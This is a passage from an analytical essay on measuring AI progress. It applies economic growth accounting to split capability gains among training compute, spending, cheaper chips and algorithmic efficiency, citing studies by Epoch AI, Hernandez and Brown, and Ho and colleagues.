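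Cunningham and colleagues use the slope for a further purpose. They want to know how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which is hard to measure directly, and they infer it from the response to compute. The inference requires capability to depend on the two factors only through their product:

capability = f(A × C)

A 1% rise in either factor then has the same effect on capability, so the two elasticities are equal. One estimate is that a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency should then also add about 4.5 points.

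Each factor's contribution depends on how much it grew as well as on its elasticity, so factors with equal elasticities can contribute different amounts. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, the older estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho's 2026 estimate of efficiency growth, which covers the whole development process including post-training, is tenfold a year. At that rate, compute's share falls to 40%.

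### Where the analogy breaks down

A country's output has a natural unit because goods have prices, which let statisticians add cars to haircuts, but capability has no such unit. A benchmark index weights tests by statistical fit, not by what anyone would pay for the skills. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch index, which gives it an elasticity of about 6.5 with respect to compute. If they had divided the index by ten first, the elasticity would have been 0.65. Neither number is meaningful by itself, and a statement such as "capability grew by 20%" is just as arbitrary. Converting the residual into an equivalent amount of compute avoids this problem but relies on the slope twice.

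Data quality raises the same problem that Jorgenson and Griliches found with labour. Training compute depends on the number of tokens, not their quality, so the gain from better text goes into the residual. In principle, one could build a quality-adjusted index of data, as economists did for labour. But Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so for now there is little to build it from.

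Measurement error also ends up in the residual, especially now that many developers have stopped publishing their training compute. If a company used twice as much compute as outsiders estimate, the residual includes a factor of two that came from compute rather than algorithms.

The most serious difficulty is that a single multiplier A treats better methods as neutral, equally useful whatever the mix and quantity of inputs. A method might instead mainly help a developer get more from limited data, in which case it is worth more to a developer who is short of data than to one who is short of chips. Or its value might depend on the scale of training, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues. Cunningham and colleagues show what that would do to the accounting with a deliberately extreme case:

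capability = min(A, C) × C

Capability here is A × C until A reaches C and C² after that, so better algorithms help only up to that point. Suppose both start at 10 and rise to 1,000. Capability then rises from 100 to 1,000,000, a 10,000-fold increase. An accountant who assumes capability = A × C throughout will credit a hundredfold to compute and a hundredfold to algorithms. But better algorithms alone would have left capability at 100, while more compute alone would have raised it to 10,000. The elasticities also stop being equal once A exceeds C, when capability has an elasticity of 2 with respect to compute and 0 with respect to algorithms.

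Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence against a scale-neutral A as conclusive, yet they still assume neutrality when they put numbers into their own model. They also explain why the past may exaggerate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. While compute was growing quickly, developers had little reason to look for methods that improve small runs. If compute stopped growing, they might direct their research there, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Algorithms developed during a boom in compute would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find without one.

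### Better algorithms can induce spending on compute

Growth accounting measures how much each input grew but doesn't explain why, so it can seriously mislead anyone who reads the results causally. In Solow's own model of long-run growth, a country saves a constant fraction of its income, so capital eventually grows as fast as output. If total factor productivity grows by 1.4% a year and capital's share of income is 30%, output per hour and capital per hour both grow by 1.4/0.7 = 2% a year. Growth accounting attributes 0.6 percentage points of the growth in output per hour, or 30% of it, to capital. Yet capital per hour keeps growing only because productivity is rising, and without productivity growth, capital and output per hour would both eventually stop growing.

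AI companies may be in a similar position. A better algorithm makes each unit of compute more valuable, the resulting models bring in revenue, and the company buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and think it obviously already operates within individual firms.

It is unclear how strongly better algorithms affect spending on compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, but outside investors finance most of the spending, so spending depends more on expectations than on current sales. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That increase could be a response to better algorithms, or to a belief that scaling up will keep yielding gains. Better algorithms could even reduce spending if customers were satisfied with today's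 capabilities and wanted only lower prices.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers buy 0.5% more compute for each 1% improvement in efficiency. A threefold gain in efficiency would then lead them to buy 1.7 times as much compute, which is more than a third of the 4.5-fold growth in compute, measured in logarithms. Crediting algorithms with this induced compute would raise their share of the growth in effective compute from 42% to 63%.

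### Compute spent on experiments

Compute also affects algorithms, because researchers use it to find better ones. Using press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute to run models for users. Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it combined a likely cluster size of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days, and typical rental prices.

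The final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of total research and development spending. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The total is approximate because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over.

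In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use stock-market filings by two Chinese developers to estimate that final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation but Z.ai's, which is close to OpenAI's, does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the operations performed is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

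Still, studies that count only the final run credit much of what the other spending achieved to algorithms.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. He added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, and the total was often modest. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute later used to train GPT-3. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute, in some cases because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers did not need to train a model to check the result.

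Among the others, the compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half could have been developed on eight H100 chips.

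Barnett's small numbers and Epoch's large ones are compatible, because Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers about ideas that worked. He leaves out failed ideas and most later tests of whether a method still works at scale, which can take far more compute than the original research. His figures therefore understate what the field spent, but not necessarily what it needed to spend, since researchers with less compute would presumably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

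### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

If research compute stopped growing, companies could hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, to choose and design experiments more carefully. Whether this would work depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research.

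The difference is very large when inputs change over a wide range. In a standard production function with constant σ and equal weight on compute and labour, multiplying the number of researchers by 100 while compute stays fixed raises research output about 35-fold if σ = 2.58, but only 3.7-fold if σ = 0.7. With σ = 0.7, even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't raise output much more than fivefold, and with σ = 0, adding researchers doesn't raise it at all.

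The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). They collected wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. In their baseline model, this pattern implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

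The alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to be near the size of the current frontier model, so the input is the number of such experiments a company can afford. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, but spending still shifted from labour to experiments, as expected if the two are complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

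Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative model, this fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

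The middle case above comes from an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes an Epoch AI post that cites this figure. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. The evidence is therefore indirect, and AI research may differ from manufacturing in this respect.

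### Growth accounting for the algorithms themselves

Cunningham and colleagues also apply growth accounting to research, whose inputs are human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute for AI systems that help with research. If a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, just as income shares do in Solow's method. Research effort then grows at the average rate of the three inputs, weighted by their shares of spending.

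Companies publish too little data to calculate the weights. The number of staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples annually. Algorithmic efficiency also triples each year on the estimate they use, which suggests that each 1% increase in research effort has raised efficiency by about 1%.

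This accounting attributes more of the progress to compute and less to algorithms. Suppose experiments make up half of research spending and all research inputs grow at the same rate. Compute then accounts for half of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and other research inputs account for only 21% of the growth in effective compute, instead of 42%. Under the earlier assumption about induced spending, algorithms accounted for 63%. All three calculations use the same growth rates for compute and efficiency.

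Cunningham and colleagues also use their model to ask whether AI progress could speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if human staff and compute stay fixed. With a return to research of 1 and a capability elasticity of 6.5, each additional point on the Epoch index would have to make research about 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15) for progress to speed up.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that its Claude models made them four times as productive. This comes to 9% per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' reports are probably too high. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though they expect the figure to rise. The threshold is uncertain, partly because research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share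 of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

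## Adding up the inputs: spending, cheaper chips and algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to divide AI progress is to set capability aside and add up the inputs. Effective compute is physical compute times algorithmic efficiency, and a developer's physical compute is the money it spends times the computation each dollar buys. It follows that

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

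where each growth figure is a multiple per year. As before, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the logarithms. If spending doubles in a year, chip prices stay put and efficiency quadruples, effective compute rises eightfold. That is three doublings, one from spending and two from efficiency, so spending gets a third of the credit.

The equation is true by definition, so any error must come from the numbers put into it. Researchers usually take these from separate datasets that cover different models and years. They can check them by multiplying growth in spending by growth in price-performance and comparing the result with independent estimates of growth in training compute.

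### The first AI version, 2012 to 2018

Hernandez and Brown made the first calculation of this kind for modern AI, the one that gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. To get their efficiency factor, they trained open-source versions of well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images. The count is the number of operations per image, times the images per pass through the dataset, times the number of passes. ShuffleNet, the most efficient model up to 2018, needed 4.5 times fewer passes than AlexNet and 5.5 times fewer operations in each, or about 25 times fewer operations in total. EfficientNet raised the factor to 44 in 2019.

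These factors are sensitive to details that have little to do with progress. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the factor of 44 would have been 30. A smoother schedule for the newer models' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

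Hernandez and Brown split an earlier OpenAI estimate of 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest runs into Moore's law and everything else. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 8 over six years. The remaining factor of 37,500 comes from spending and parallelisation, which means buying more chips and learning to use more of them at once. On a log scale, spending and parallelisation account for 67% of the growth in effective compute, better chips for 13% and algorithms for 20%.

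The 20% share for algorithms is probably too low. The 300,000-fold series ends with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which spent most of its training compute on simulated games. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero from its own trend as an outlier, because including it makes compute seem to grow faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for notable models, or about 4,750-fold over six years. With that figure, algorithms' share rises to 28%.

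The factor of 25 may also be too small. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in only three years. They also suggest that the earlier advances their method leaves out might be worth a factor of 100 or more. If we multiply 25 by 100 and keep the lower figure for compute, algorithms account for 48%. Hernandez and Brown were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

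### The 22-billion-fold picture

Ho and colleagues reached a similar result for language models between 2014 and 2023. Extrapolating their estimate of algorithmic progress over the whole period gives a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute doubled roughly every six months, growing about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives about 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues attribute "slightly under two-thirds" of this growth to physical compute, though its share is 58% when calculated using logarithms.

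We can split the compute part if we assume that the computation a dollar buys grew 1.38-fold a year, a common estimate for the graphics chips (GPUs) used in AI. Over the decade, cheaper chips then contributed a factor of 25 and higher spending a factor of 40,000. The shares are 44% for spending, 14% for cheaper chips and 42% for algorithms.

Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They have never observed so large a gain, and they expect some older improvements, such as particular tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) or training settings, to lose their value as models grow. Some recent methods might do little or nothing for a small model. They therefore see no compelling evidence that a developer could match a much larger model by applying every modern innovation to an extremely small one. The 22,000 figure describes a trend line, not how much compute could be saved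 on a training run the size of those in 2014.

Statistical error alone makes the split between compute and algorithms very uncertain. In the preferred model, the 95% interval for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, efficiency would grow about 340-fold at the slow end and more than 100-million-fold at the fast end. With compute growth fixed at a million-fold, algorithms' share would be 30% at the slow end and 57% at the fast end.

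### What training runs cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of final training runs for 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it was released. Chips outlast a single run, so the estimate charges each run only for the value its hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. The paper assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year because newer chips do more for the same money. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but by this method its final training run cost only about $40 million, including electricity.

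By this measure, the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the average cost but gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year. The choice of measure therefore matters little here, because the identity needs only growth rates.

The series leaves out a good deal of what developers pay for. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of the whole development process for four models. They had no figures for the cost of buying data or of buildings. Staff costs were a similar fraction of the total for GPT-3 and GPT-4, so leaving them out may not change the spending trend much.

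For these years, multiplying the 2.4-fold annual growth in spending by the 1.38-fold growth in price-performance gives 3.3-fold a year, but the compute of the largest runs grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Part of the gap may arise because the 1.38 is for 32-bit arithmetic, and developers had moved to faster 16-bit arithmetic. Cottier and colleagues also had to estimate the cost of Google's own chips, which Google didn't sell, and errors in those estimates may contribute. Without models trained on those chips, spending grew 2.9-fold a year, which brings the product to 4.0, close to the measured growth.

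The more recent figures fit together better. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual growth reported for frontier language models since 2020.

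### What a dollar buys

The 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar is an average over an uneven three years. Epoch AI calculated it from quarterly sales of 24 kinds of chip, weighting each by how much buyers spent on it (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66). Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled annually as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. The share of progress attributed to cheaper chips therefore depends heavily on the period used. If compute grows 5.2-fold and efficiency threefold a year, cheaper chips account for 2% of the combined growth at the slow rate and 25% at the fast one. Spending's share is smaller by the same amount at the fast rate, while algorithms' share is unchanged.

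Some of the variation in price-performance has nothing to do with technology. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 at the end of 2025, but Epoch values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at the market price, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. A developer that switched to its own chips would get a jump in price-performance, in large part because it would no longer pay that margin.

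### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Growth in physical compute can also be broken down without using prices. Epoch AI fitted separate trends for the largest training runs since 2018 and found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in compute, faster chips for 27% and longer runs for 33%.

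Pilz and colleagues studied computers rather than training runs, using a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. From 2019 to 2025, the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew 2.5-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, somewhat less than Epoch's figure for all chips sold since 2023. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

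Longer runs will probably stop contributing soon. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting T years before that date gives it T years of computation, but it also commits the developer to the chips and methods available at the start. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. With price-performance growing 1.35-fold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches the limit in Epoch AI's analysis, which expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, though its 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, the same formula gives a limit of only 4.6 months.

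The supply of chips could also slow the growth of training compute. According to Epoch's dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half as fast as the trend in training compute. Final training runs can grow faster than the supply for a while by using a larger share of it. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed, so runs had some room to grow. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept growing threefold, algorithms' share of progress would rise to 55% without any improvement in research.

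### Gains that fit under either heading

Several of the improvements in these series, such as lower precision, come partly from hardware and partly from software. A chip can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and training-compute figures count each operation as one FLOP either way. Chip designers had to build in the shorter formats, and researchers had to find ways to train with less precise numbers without making the model worse. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the performance of leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.0-fold in the fastest format each system supported, which suggests that lower precision contributed a factor of about 1.1 a year.

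Epoch's price-performance series excludes the gain from lower precision by design. It multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. Anyone using the series to add up the inputs would need to include a separate factor for precision or count the gain under another factor.

Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, is just as hard to assign to compute or to algorithms. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% throughout. Epoch found only 22 models with usable estimates, and among these utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2). Much of the work that raises utilisation is programming. For example, FlashAttention speeds up a central step of the transformer by moving less data in and out of memory. Ho and colleagues list it among algorithmic innovations, but it doesn't reduce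 the number of operations, so its benefit counts as compute when inputs are measured in FLOP. Hernandez and Brown likewise left precision and utilisation out of their algorithmic factor.

Even the number of chips used depends partly on algorithms. Hernandez and Brown point out that a researcher with a deadline is limited both by how many chips the budget allows and by how many can usefully work on one model at once, which is a scientific question. Their accounting includes this second limit under spending.

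Measuring progress in dollars avoids these decisions but obscures the causes. Hernandez and Brown describe a public competition to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy, in which entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold in about four years. Cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of those chips must account for much of the rest of the cost reduction, but the dollar figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

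| Improvement | Growth per year | Usual heading | Case for another heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.6 to 1.7 | Spending | Methods for running many chips at once |
| Longer runs | 1.4 to 1.5 | Spending | Little |
| Faster chips | 1.4 to 1.6 | Price-performance | Spending, where faster chips cost more |
| Lower precision | about 1.1 | Compute | Algorithms |
| Higher utilisation | about 1.1 | Compute | Algorithms |

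Counting precision and utilisation as algorithms rather than compute would raise algorithms' share from 40% to 47%, given Epoch's current figures for compute and threefold growth in efficiency. The same ambiguity applies to running trained models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra factor of 1.8 might come from faster memory, better networks or better serving software, and only some of that would normally count as algorithmic.

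### How much depends on the efficiency rate

These bookkeeping choices matter less than the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The next table keeps Epoch's current figures for spending (3.5-fold a year) and price-performance (1.49-fold) and varies only the efficiency rate. The efficiency rates come from estimates that Anson Ho compiled in his essay for Epoch AI.

| Efficiency growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Spending | Cheaper chips | Algorithms |
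|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Anson Ho's range | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues' study of language models to 2023 | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 20× | MIRI's forecast | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| 50× | High end of Anson Ho's range | 23% | 7% | 70% |

Algorithms and physical compute contribute equally when algorithmic efficiency grows 5.2-fold a year. Most published estimates have intervals that include this value, so they don't establish which contributes more. Using the older figure of 4.2-fold growth for physical compute matters less, adding only three or four percentage points to algorithms' share in the rows for threefold and tenfold efficiency growth. Cheaper chips never account for more than about a sixth of the total.

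The rates in the table also measure different things, and some shouldn't be multiplied by the growth in frontier spending. MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, some of which may come from distillation. If so, multiplying it by the growth in frontier compute counts some of the larger models' compute twice, the second time as algorithmic progress.

### Have algorithms overtaken compute?

By 2023 there was already a case that algorithmic efficiency was catching up with compute as a source of AI progress. In Hernandez and Brown's figures, compute doubled about every four months and efficiency only every 16. But compute growth appeared to slow almost at once. GPT-4, released more than five years after AlphaGo Zero, used only one or two orders of magnitude more compute. Meanwhile, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that efficiency in image classification doubled every nine months. Chinchilla and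 better prompting also seemed to bring large gains for language models without a bigger budget.

The compute half of this argument has not held up well. Some of the apparent slowdown came from measuring from AlphaGo Zero, the outlier that Epoch excludes. Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months, which is faster than efficiency improved in either Erdil and Besiroglu's study or Ho and colleagues'. Algorithms can contribute more than compute now only if efficiency is growing faster than those studies found.

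Anson Ho thinks it probably does. His best guess is tenfold a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves every 3.6 months. Unlike the older threefold estimate, his includes post-training, where early reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) brought roughly a tenfold gain on some mathematics and science benchmarks. Writing in early 2026, he also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. When training compute falls, the identity attributes more than 100% of the growth to algorithms and a negative share to compute, so it is only informative over several years.

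Ho's 80% interval, 2 to 50, is wide enough that compute could easily still be contributing more, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of his worries is that, at tenfold growth a year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 should be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two don't look very different as algorithms. Better data could explain much of this discrepancy, and so could methods that help more in larger training runs. If such methods are the explanation, part of the million-fold gain would disappear if compute had stayed at GPT-2's level, so it would be a mistake to credit all of it to algorithms.

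### Shares of inputs and shares of capability

The percentages in the table show how much each input contributed to the growth of effective compute. They apply to the growth of capability only if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute and a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. One can therefore accept every number in the table and still reject the conclusion that algorithms account for most of the gain in capability.

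Ho and colleagues' study gives both kinds of answer. Based on extrapolated trends, it attributes 42% of the growth in effective compute to algorithms. The same team also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in models' predictions. According to Epoch AI's summary, this attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. The percentages need not match, because the second calculation measures perplexity and compares particular pairs of models. The second is better for explaining why language models improved, while the first is more useful for projecting how fast effective compute will grow.

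Capability gains can also be used to roughly check the rate of algorithmic efficiency growth. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. At that rate, a 14-point gain would take 3.1 doublings of effective compute, or about 8.6-fold growth a year. If physical compute grew 5.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.7-fold and contributed less than a quarter of the doublings.

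Tenfold growth in efficiency would instead make effective compute grow 52-fold a year, or 5.7 doublings, so each doubling would add only about 2.5 points. The figure of 4.5 points per doubling may be too high for recent models. The compute behind the best models may also have grown much less than fivefold a year since 2024, as Ho's remark about the year before his essay suggests. If it only doubled each year, the 4.5-point slope would imply that efficiency grew 4.3-fold a year, and algorithms would account for about two-thirds of the total.

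## Regression studies of image classifiers and language models up to 2023

Adding up inputs requires an estimate of algorithmic progress from another study, and it doesn't show how much each input contributed to capability. Two studies estimated algorithmic progress and these contributions together, using other researchers' published results. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in 2022, and Ho and colleagues, a team that included both of them, did it for language models in 2024.

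The two studies follow the same steps:

1. Collect many models whose size, training data, publication date and score are known.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the score from the scale of training and the date.
3. Treat whatever improvement goes with the date, at a given scale, as algorithmic progress.
4. Use the formula to predict the scores of models nobody trained, such as one with 2012 methods and 2019 compute, and calculate Shapley shares from the predictions.

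In their main analyses, neither team gave the formula any information about the methods a model used. "Algorithms" here means the passage of time.

### Image classifiers since AlexNet

Erdil and Besiroglu used ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs on which researchers had compared classifiers for a decade. Their dataset has 124 models, which they compared by top-1 accuracy, the fraction of test images for which a model's first guess is right. They took at most three models from any one paper and left out later re-implementations of old models, which might benefit from better software than the originals had. Most papers don't report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's architecture and the number of training passes, or from the chips used and the length of the run.

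The fitted formula is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

where σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used. C is the logarithm of an effective compute budget and D the logarithm of an effective data budget. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down. For AlexNet itself it predicts 61%, close to the actual 63% or so.

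Each year adds 0.159 to C, about as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute, so the compute needed for a given C halves roughly every eight months. Averaging over many resampled versions of the dataset gives a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The yearly gain in D is too small to distinguish from zero.

For example, the formula predicts 76% accuracy for a hypothetical classifier from 2016 with 20 times AlexNet's compute and the same images. It predicts 68% with only the extra compute and 71% with only the four years of better methods. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be added, algorithms account for 60% of the improvement and compute for 40%. If the same classifier had come out in 2018, algorithms would account for 69%.

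These are some of the shares the study reports for real pairs:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
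| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 are networks from the mid-2010s, trained on the same images as AlexNet. BiT-L and ViT-e are later Google models trained on far larger datasets. Across the study's eleven pairs, algorithms account for 25% to 70% of the improvement, compute for 30% to 55%, and data for the rest. Shares calculated in log-odds are nearly the same. Epoch AI summarizes the split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, which fits the pairs comparing AlexNet with the latest models better than it fits the others.

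The algorithmic share is largest in the early years, when several years of progress came with only modest growth in compute and none in data. The published table also contains a mistake, since it lists the accuracy gain from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 as 24.0 percentage points, but the other rows imply 17.6. It is unclear whether this affects the shares.

The halving time of nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had found. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that this is partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. By their formula, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.7 months for 88%, which is near the limit of what the best models had achieved. But the formula gives less than eight months even at AlexNet's level, so the choice of target can't explain most of the gap. The uncertainty in the nine-month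 estimate may be a better explanation, since its wide interval includes 16 months.

### Language models on Wikipedia and newspaper text

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had all the data they needed for 231 of these models. They measured perplexity on three benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

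Their formula is the Chinchilla scaling law with time added:

L = (a/N^α) × e^(−gt) + (b/D^β) × e^(−ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, g is the yearly progress in using parameters and h is the yearly progress in using data. The formula leaves out the floor L∞ because the data were too poor to estimate it, but a version with L∞ gave a similar rate of progress.

The team chose this formula from 15 versions, which differed, for example, in whether each benchmark had its own constants and whether the exponents could change over time. They fitted each version with six strengths of a penalty against extreme values, giving 90 specifications. They compared these using leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to all the models but one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every model. The version they preferred has separate constants for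 each benchmark but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It explains about 91% of the variation in models it has not been fitted to.

This exercise also tests whether the date matters at all. With the best penalty, the preferred version has a mean squared prediction error of 0.047, compared with 0.063 for the same scaling law without a date. Giving transformers their own exponents, still without a date, lowers the error to 0.057, so about two-fifths of what the date seemed to add could come from the change of architecture. Including both the date and separate exponents for transformers lowers it to 0.044, so there does seem to be some steady progress beyond the transformer. This version predicts slightly better than the preferred one, although the paper's text says the opposite. The difference is small, and noisy data on 231 models are probably not enough to show which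 form is right.

### How fast the compute requirement fell

In the preferred version, the exponents are 0.083 for parameters and 0.030 for data. The yearly progress h is 0.038, while g is about zero. Doubling the data lowers the data term by 2.1% and a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by 3.7%, so a year of progress has about the same effect as using 3.5 times as much data. This estimate is loose because it depends on the ratio of two small numbers, each with a large error.

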